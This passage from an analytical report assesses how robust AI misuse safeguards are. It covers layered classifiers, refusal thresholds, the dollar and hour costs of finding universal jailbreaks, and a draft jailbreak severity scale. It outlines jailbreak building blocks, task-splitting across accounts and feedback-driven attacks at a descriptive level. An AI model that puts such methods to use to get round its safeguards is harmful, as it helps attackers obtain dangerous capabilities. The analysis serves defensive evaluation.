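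Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original, using the 0.38% from the 2025 paper as the baseline. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, refusals fell by only about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

### Different blind spots

Sharma and colleagues describe their defence as a "swiss-cheese" model, in which every layer has holes but a request gets through only if the holes line up. This gives less protection if the layers tend to fail on the same requests.

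As an invented example, suppose each layer misses 10% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, two layers together miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. Suppose instead that 5% of harmful requests use a disguise that defeats every layer. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but half of the requests it misses also get past every other layer.

| Number of layers | Harmful requests missed, independent failures | Harmful requests missed, shared blind spot |
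|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

When the layers share a blind spot, adding a third makes almost no difference, and a fourth makes even less. The developer would do better to add one layer that can detect the disguise, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence of how often real safeguards fail on the same prompts. They reran a sample of their red teamers' prompts with different combinations of safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% with refusal training, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% when an output classifier was added too. (The first figure is low probably because the red teamers had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.) The output classifier therefore stopped about three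 quarters of the attacks that the input classifier let through, so the two did not always fail on the same prompts. Refusal training made little difference, but the red teamers had written these prompts to get around safeguards that included it.

Using about 7,000 exchanges from red teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though a second classifier takes far more compute than a probe. The probe and the classifiers were trained on similar data, so the advantage seems to come from the probe using a different kind of information.

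An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in the New York Times report said that bypassing one layer "doesn't bypass the others". That is true only to the extent that the layers fail on different requests. Testing each layer separately can't show whether they do, which is one reason developers in the Frontier Model Forum test their safeguards in combination as well as one at a time.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In some of OpenAI's tests of Astra's refusal training, the model therefore passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Bans help by limiting how many attempts a customer can make. At the same odds, a customer banned after 20 attempts would have only a 2% chance of success.

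Correlation also matters across the steps of an attacker's project. Sharma and colleagues give a simple model of a multi-step scientific process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is only 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because the same technique works at nearly every step, which is why both papers concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

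### Where to draw the line

A classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service receives a million requests a day and 20 of them are harmful. A lenient threshold might stop 16 of the harmful requests and block 500 legitimate ones. A strict threshold might stop 19 but block 20,000 legitimate ones. The strict threshold would therefore block 19,500 more legitimate requests a day to stop three more harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those three could do.

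Anthropic chooses strict thresholds for its most capable models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely, knowing that this would frustrate users.

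The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may get answers only to requests within the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic thought all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor ones of this kind.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | How Fable 5's classifiers treat it |
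|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, developing malware | Meant to block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Meant to block it until Anthropic can better restrict access to known good actors |
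| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Not meant to block it, though some false alarms occur |

The second category is the hardest to handle because a security professional with a client's permission and a criminal without it may send exactly the same request. The boundary between the second and third categories also shifts with what other models can do. Once several widely available models can find a certain kind of vulnerability, blocking Fable 5 from finding it mostly hurts defenders. By September 2026, Anthropic let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities but still blocked it from developing exploits for them. Partly as a result, Anthropic's newest cybersecurity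 safeguards produced 60% fewer false alarms.

Fixing a weakness in a safeguard can also make it flag more harmless requests. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop one reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic initially used an extreme safety margin for biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on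 harmful and dual-use requests but gives no figure for this, so the published results show the benefit to users much better than any increase in missed harmful requests.

The remaining disruption to legitimate work mostly affects specialists. Fable 5 still won't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, which Anthropic says makes it unusable for professional biology research. Sharma and colleagues found that their earlier classifiers also raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. An average refusal rate of 0.05% can therefore hide a much higher rate for people who work closest to the forbidden topics. OpenAI also expects Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately wants, sometimes on tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity.

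### Why complete robustness is so hard

A developer can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even the meaningful ones are far too numerous to check. The 198,000 queries against Anthropic's final system are a large sample by the standards of the field, but they can't rule out weaknesses to inputs that weren't tested. Attackers also have an advantage because they can study a safeguard that is already in use and look for whatever its training data left out.

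Better classifiers won't completely solve the problem of dual-use requests, because sometimes the harmful and harmless versions are the same. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to exploit this ambiguity to make a dangerous project look like ordinary research.

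An attacker may also be able to divide a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time is unlikely to detect this, since each exchange may be harmless on its own. Later analysis can connect the parts if they come from one account, but this is harder if the attacker spreads them over several accounts. A company also can't see the parts sent to its competitors.

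For these reasons, even the companies that build the safeguards don't claim they are unbreakable. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and it expects people to keep finding minor ones and some that are harmful but narrow. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who also runs the AI security company Gray Swan AI, says in the New York Times report that determined people can bypass guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort".

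Anthropic claims, more optimistically, that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks very hard to produce, and that the other layers limit the damage when one succeeds. This can be true even if perfect robustness is impossible, because in the uplift model, delay alone deters many attackers. Fredrikson was talking about guardrails in general, which vary a lot between companies, so his remark doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about its strongest systems.

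Forcing attackers to disguise their requests can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that break up the request and disguise the answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with the other. A novice who can't tell which answers are wrong would have trouble relying on either jailbreak. But the researchers point out that the gap between the two suggests attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

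Results from the third system in the table, which put a classifier that needs little compute in front of the exchange classifier, give some support to both views. No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Most of the novices in the risk models above therefore probably could not have broken the system unless an expert shared the method with them.

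## How much effort does a jailbreak take?

No developer claims that its safeguards are unbreakable, so a risk model has to estimate how much effort it takes to break them. Testers have mostly measured this effort as either money spent on requests to the model or hours of work by skilled people. The two measures can give different results for the same model. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, withstood every attack in a test that measured cost in dollars. But according to a document OpenAI published the same month, government experts had found ways past the model's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of their testing, often within hours.

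### A test with 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran the test that measured cost in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of sending the same attacks to four leading models: Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

The researchers used an AI model to draft 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half, which outside experts reviewed, are technical requests whose content is harmful whatever purpose the person gives. The other half make the harmful purpose plain. Without a jailbreak, the models refused almost every request, even when each was repeated ten times. Fable 5 answered none of the 360, Gemini and Sol answered one each,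 and Grok answered 15.

The attacks combine 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks fall into broad classes, such as role-play, false claims of authority and disguised text, and can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red teamer assembled from blocks that tend to work. The red teamer did not tailor these 500 to any particular model.

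To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it got answers to at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed again, on all 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
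|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert's advantage seems to come mostly from leaving out building blocks that don't help. Each model was weakest in the same domains against both kinds of attack, so the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

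A newer model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. But in every other domain, the number of universal jailbreaks was similar or larger for Grok 4.5.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it puts the price of an attack that works on Grok "across every domain we tested" at $58. When the researchers sent harmful biology requests without a jailbreak, all four services blocked at least 80% of them before the model produced any text. On Gemini, this early blocking stopped almost no requests in the other four domains. This extra layer of protection may explain much of the difference between biology and the other domains. It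 can't be the only effective protection, though, because Sol had little early blocking for chemistry or explosives and still had no universal jailbreaks there.

Errors in the automated grading may also have hidden some jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues compared the graders with human judgements of 600 answers, the graders had counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes but had missed 23.6% of the successes, including a third of those in biology. If they missed successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors can't be quite that even, since ten combinations passed the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3, but the absence of biology jailbreaks is still weaker evidence of good safeguards than it first appears.

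### From test results to a price

The $58 figure for Grok is the total cost of the random search's requests, about $3,700, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of testing combinations in random order until one works.

This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Any combination that survives gets a longer test of 103 requests, including the first eight. The researchers chose 103 so that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak that really works only 75% of the time, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time. The expected cost is:

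cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (1/u) × r

Here *c* is the average price of one request, *s* is the share of combinations that pass the short test, and *u* is the share that pass both tests. The last factor, *r*, is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and larger if many are near-duplicates.

As an invented example, suppose a request costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations survive the short test, 2% pass both, and *r* is 2. Testing a combination takes 17.5 requests on average, which cost about 88 cents. The attacker expects to test 50 combinations for about $44, and the adjustment for near-duplicates doubles this to $88. An attacker who sent all 103 requests for every combination, instead of dropping those that failed the short test, would spend $515.

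With the real data, the estimates for the four non-biology domains range from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the short test, they rise to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so it is much more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

The ranking of domains is less stable. According to FAR.AI's announcement, Grok's weakest domain was cyber, at an average cost of $24 per jailbreak. In the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, at $206. The second estimate gives less weight to jailbreaks that are variations on one idea or only just reach the 75% threshold, and many of the cyber jailbreaks may fall into one of these groups.

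The adjustment for near-duplicates is also debatable. Timm and colleagues argue that a model with ten different weaknesses is easier to break than one with ten versions of the same weakness. That makes sense for attackers who come up with their own ideas. But if an attacker tries this set of combinations in random order, the length of the search depends only on the share that succeed.

### What the $14,000 figure means

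Fable 5 and Sol had no successes, so *u* would be zero and the formula would give an infinite cost. The researchers instead calculate how large *u* could be without making their result surprising. If a share *u* of all possible combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is:

(1 − u)^1000

This chance is about 5% when *u* is 0.3%, and lower when *u* is larger. So if any combinations work, they are probably no more than 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would need to test about 333 combinations on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that this search would cost at least $14,200.

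It is a lower bound on the average effort, so a lucky attacker could need much less. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, about one attacker in ten would find a working one within 35 attempts.

The $14,200 figure is also less specific than it looks. It is the same for Fable 5, for Sol, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, although the formula uses each model's own prices. It is the same with and without the short test. By the formula, the short test should make the bound much lower, because when almost no combinations survive it, an attacker would send about eight requests per combination instead of 103. The figure is best treated as a rough limit on what the test could detect, and it does not show that the two strongest models are equally strong.

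Other limits of the method affect the estimates in different directions. The researchers tested only fixed attacks, in which they wrote the prompts in advance and did not change them in response to the model's answers. They left out methods that adapt to a particular model, which cost more per attempt but can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, announced one such method in February 2026, describing it as an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The $14,200 estimate may be too high for attackers who can use such methods.

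The dollar figures are too low for most other attackers, who would not start with FAR.AI's tools. The figures leave out the work of collecting the building blocks, writing the software and grading the answers. They also leave out account bans. Even against Grok, where about one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak in some domain, an attacker would expect to send more than 120 openly harmful requests in the short tests alone. If a company closed accounts after a few dozen such requests, the attacker would have to keep opening new ones.

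Timm and colleagues present the test as a minimum standard. They argue that a model that fails lacks defences other companies already use, and that a model may still be insecure even if it passes.

### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on AISI's red team, said the team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in expert effort and adds that both attacks targeted biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains.

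That is real progress, but the two times aren't directly comparable. The team broke the first model in 10 minutes by reusing a public attack it already knew, while the seven hours for the second model seem to include finding a method. Part of the improvement may therefore be that the second developer had blocked the attacks already circulating.

The time also varies a lot within a single model. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. This is why a company can document strong safeguards in one domain while people on social media post harmful answers from another. Across companies, the time to jailbreak their latest models ranged from around 30 minutes to around five hours.

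Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate work by developers, such as adding classifiers, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a jailbreaking competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation. Timm and colleagues say the strongest safeguards they tested appear to result from more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

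By December 2025, AISI had jailbroken every model it had tested. In 2026, AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

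OpenAI reports the results for GPT-5.6 Sol in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). AISI tested the safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, although OpenAI tried to repair the weaknesses after each one. Some jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI says the updated Sol it released in August 2026 uses the same set of safeguards.

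### Why Sol passed one test and failed the other

FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, only days after OpenAI published the AISI results. The two tests differed in several ways.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500 fixed combinations | New attacks by specialists over several rounds |
| What the testers could see | The model's answers | Also the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and live decisions from the classifiers |
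| Tasks | Written answers to harmful requests | Included long tasks that the model carried out as an agent |
| Version of Sol | Released model | Successive versions up to launch |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Found in every round, all in cybersecurity |

Feedback is probably the most important difference. A lock with five dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, can take up to 100,000 attempts to open if the only feedback is whether it opened, but at most 50 if each dial clicks at the right number. Similarly, a tester who sees what a classifier flagged, and why, can fix one part of an attack at a time. FAR.AI's random search did not use the result of one attempt to improve the next.

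Real attackers don't get this inside information, though they can learn something from which requests the model refuses, so they would probably need longer than AISI did. OpenAI gave testers the extra access so that they could find weak points faster than customers could. AISI's times are therefore a cautious estimate for a skilled attacker, but a poor guide to how long a novice would take.

The choice of domain may also matter. OpenAI tested its monitoring system on difficult examples, some of them borderline, and it caught 94.8% of the biology examples but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. An attacker would therefore have had more gaps to find in cybersecurity, where AISI succeeded.

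Finally, by the time FAR.AI ran its test, OpenAI had already dealt with the jailbreaks AISI had reported, and those repairs may also have blocked related attacks in FAR.AI's collection. The two results are compatible. Finding a weakness in Sol was hard with recombined public attacks, but much easier for specialists who could study the safeguards.

### Bug bounties and developers' own searches

Developers also report how long people have searched without finding a jailbreak. Many of these hours come from bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses. According to SC World, a cybersecurity news outlet, the public bounty for Fable 5 involved about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreaks, but they did find two that worked only on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use. A private bounty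 with 2,000 submissions found no jailbreaks. 10a Labs, an outside testing company, also tried for 20 hours and failed to create ransomware with an older Claude model behind Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, AISI and private companies spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5 before launch. In June 2026 it stated that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity. If so, Fable 5 had held up better than the models AISI had tested by the end of 2025. But its safeguards are also very strict. In FAR.AI's test, when harmful requests came without a jailbreak, the safeguards blocked all of them before the model could respond. They also block a good deal of legitimate security work.

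The reasoning behind FAR.AI's lower bound also applies to hours. If people find jailbreaks at a constant rate, a 1,000-hour search without success suggests that an average participant would need at least 333 hours to find one. That is almost 50 times the seven hours AISI took with its stronger model in 2025. But the comparison overstates Fable 5's resistance, because a bounty attracts people of very different abilities, and a thousand hours of casual attempts may reveal less than 20 hours of work by a specialist team.

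Even 333 hours may not be much protection once a model is public and many more people can search for jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so a tiny share of them could do more testing than was done before launch.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, later announced that it had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5. That is the company's own count, and it uses such discoveries to sell its services. Neither claim shows that anyone had found a universal jailbreak, and a count means little without some measure of how serious each jailbreak is.

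OpenAI relied heavily on automated searches for Sol, using more than 700,000 GPU hours (each equivalent to an hour of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip) to look for universal jailbreaks. If each hour cost $1, the total would be $700,000, or about 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound. OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming organisations more than a month to attack the safeguards. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round, which shows that a large effort by a developer does not necessarily make jailbreaking much harder for a skilled attacker.

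The jailbreak result mentioned earlier for GPT-6 Astra is a refusal rate. It is better than Sol's, which indicates that more of those attacks fail, but it doesn't measure how many hours an attacker would need to find one that works.

### Finding a jailbreak and reusing one

All of these figures describe the cost of finding a jailbreak. Someone who gets a working jailbreak from another person pays far less. If *F* is the cost of finding it, *n* is the number of people who use it and *R* is what each of them spends on using it, the average cost per person is:

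F/n + R

Suppose a jailbreak for a well-defended model costs $14,200 to find and 1,000 people use it. The search then costs $14.20 per user. A project that needs 100 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $10 more at Fable 5's output price. So a jailbreak that most novices could not afford to find becomes almost free to them once someone shares it.

Account reviews and bans are also less likely to stop someone who reuses a jailbreak a few times than someone who is searching for one. Finding a jailbreak involves many failed requests, each of which may alert the company, while someone with a working method can send only the requests they need. A longer project still leaves a pattern that the company may recognise later.

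The main limit on reusing a jailbreak is that developers can fix the weakness it exploits. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, since companies block the ones that circulate widely, so they adapted the underlying ideas and built new versions. This takes more skill than copying a prompt, but not necessarily much more. FAR.AI estimates that someone could find some of the building blocks behind its successful attacks in about 15 minutes with a search engine.

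In OpenAI's tests of Sol, the best universal jailbreak from an automated search initially completed 10.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test with all the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI added further protections. But AISI predicted that testers would find similar jailbreaks, which suggests that blocking one version often leaves related ones working.

The right estimate of effort therefore depends on the attacker. For a state with its own specialists, the relevant figure is how long those specialists take to find a new jailbreak, since the state can keep it secret and find another when it stops working. Most novices will rely on jailbreaks that other people publish, so the risk from them depends less on the 333 hours or $14,200 than on how often a universal jailbreak becomes public and how many days it keeps working.

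### Are jailbroken answers as good?

A jailbroken model can still give wrong answers. FAR.AI checked whether answers were relevant and detailed enough to act on, but not whether they were accurate. AISI similarly warns that its biology results don't show whether a novice could understand or use the information. Someone who spends $58 on a jailbreak may therefore get convincing instructions that fail.

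Earlier evidence suggested that jailbreaks could greatly reduce a model's performance. For example, the two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested made Claude Opus 4 much worse at difficult science questions.

More recent results show much smaller losses. OpenAI tested its best automated jailbreak of Sol on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off to isolate the jailbreak's effect on performance, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The universal jailbreaks that AISI found also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research indicating that the loss disappears as models become more capable, and conclude that developers can't rely on it for safety.

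The older and newer results may differ because the newer models are better at handling disguised requests, because the newer jailbreaks change the request less, or because jailbreaks reduce performance less on cybersecurity tasks than on science questions. We can't tell from these tests which of these explanations are right. OpenAI also chose its strongest jailbreak for this comparison, so a typical one could still make the answers noticeably worse.

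A jailbreak also has to keep working throughout a long task. CyberGym tasks can involve hundreds of interactions between the model and its tools, and the safeguards can interrupt any of them. If each of 200 interactions had an independent 1% chance of triggering a block that ended the task, only 13% of attempts would finish. This is one possible reason that the same jailbreak left Sol's performance almost unchanged with blocking off but completed only 10.0% of tasks with blocking on. More steps make an attack harder, but AISI's jailbreaks did get through some long tasks, so it isn't safe to assume that an attack will fail because the task is long.

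## How serious is a given jailbreak, and who decides?

Two jailbreaks that take the same effort to find can allow very different amounts of harm. One might get a model to point out a software flaw that any scanner would catch, while another might give a criminal full use of the model's hacking ability. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and customers around the world lost access to the model for almost three weeks. At the time, the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity.

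### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By the end of that week, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Given their prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The ban covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

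The government has said little in public about its reasons. According to Anthropic's statement that evening, the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. After the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The quoted remark does not explain the danger that had prompted the order.

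Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary for security professionals, plausibly explains the concern: if people can jailbreak a leading model into producing tools for cyberattacks, the wrong people may get those tools. This was more worrying with Fable 5 than with most models because it shares its weights with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says only the most skilled human experts can match at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

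On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

### What the bypass unlocked

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers no new ability. When it tested other models on what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it names, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not take this ability away from anyone.

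That is good evidence about the answers Amazon obtained but weaker evidence about the technique, because a prompt that gets a model to find an easy flaw might also get it to find a hard one. To rule this out, testers would have to try the technique on vulnerabilities that only a model like Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, but its comparison with weaker models can't establish this by itself.

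The exploit code also complicates Anthropic's account. On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, it also mentioned a demonstration of how to exploit one, but still described the episode as routine defensive work and a borderline case for the safeguards. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit development, so the safeguards seem to have missed something they were meant to block, even if this did little harm because weaker models could write the same code.

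The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that succeeded the U.S. AI Safety Institute, reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". In this summary of a government assessment, Anthropic doesn't say how CAISI rated the Amazon bypass. Resilient Cyber says CAISI independently verified that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic's post doesn't attribute that figure to CAISI.

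Anthropic's remedy, the new classifier, raises more false alarms. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive. It is also unclear how much safety the classifier adds, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. The classifier would matter more if someone used the technique to look for flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find.

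### Criticism of the government and of Anthropic

Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a widely used commercial model. It argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. It does want the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

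Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the jailbreak was minor and the US response disproportionate, while acknowledging limited knowledge of the specifics. It contrasted Washington's ad hoc order with the European Union's AI Act. It also suggested that the episode had affected other companies, since OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 in stages instead of to everyone at once.

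But Techzine also criticized Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had encouraged people to think of Mythos as something like a cyberweapon, and the government then treated it as one. The company was now using the dispute to propose rules for the whole industry. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

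The government had a reasonable case for acting before it had all the facts. If the bypass had opened up everything Mythos 5 can do, each day of access could have caused serious harm, and officials could restore the model once they knew more. That argument supports a pause of a few days better than an 18-day one, because Anthropic says it found on the first day that other public models could discover the same flaws.

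### The draft severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected partners access to Mythos models for defensive work. Amazon's researchers had reported the Fable 5 bypass, so the company was helping to decide how to rate reports like its own.

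A jailbreak is scored on four axes. The first two measure what an attacker gets from it, and the other two measure how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability (score 0) | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
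| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (score 0) | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain, or uplift, depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs expertise to tell which two, so the jailbreak scores lower. The third axis concerns skill in prompting language models. A jailbreak could be very useful to an expert hacker but so awkward to use that it also requires expertise in prompting.

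The total score puts a jailbreak at one of five levels, numbered CJS-0 to CJS-4: None, Low, Medium, High and Critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. This partly justifies adding the scores, even though the risk models above multiply their inputs, because adding points is equivalent to multiplying harm if each point multiplies harm by the same factor. For example, if each extra point on any axis tripled the expected harm, a jailbreak with two more points for capability gain and one more for discoverability would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as serious.

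On that interpretation, though, a score of zero means only that the axis adds nothing to the total, not that the jailbreak does no harm. A famous, easy and very broad jailbreak that only produced freely available information would still get many points. The draft avoids this with a stop rule. If capability gain is zero, the scoring ends there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, which Anthropic also calls "Informational".

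The sum can still give odd results when the gain is above zero. As an invented example, suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, and compare two jailbreaks:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with one vulnerability, known to one trusted researcher | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Slight help with many kinds of attack, posted online | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

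The second jailbreak may well deserve attention first, since anyone can use it. But if the single vulnerability is in software that runs on most of the world's servers, a total of 5 is far too low for the danger.

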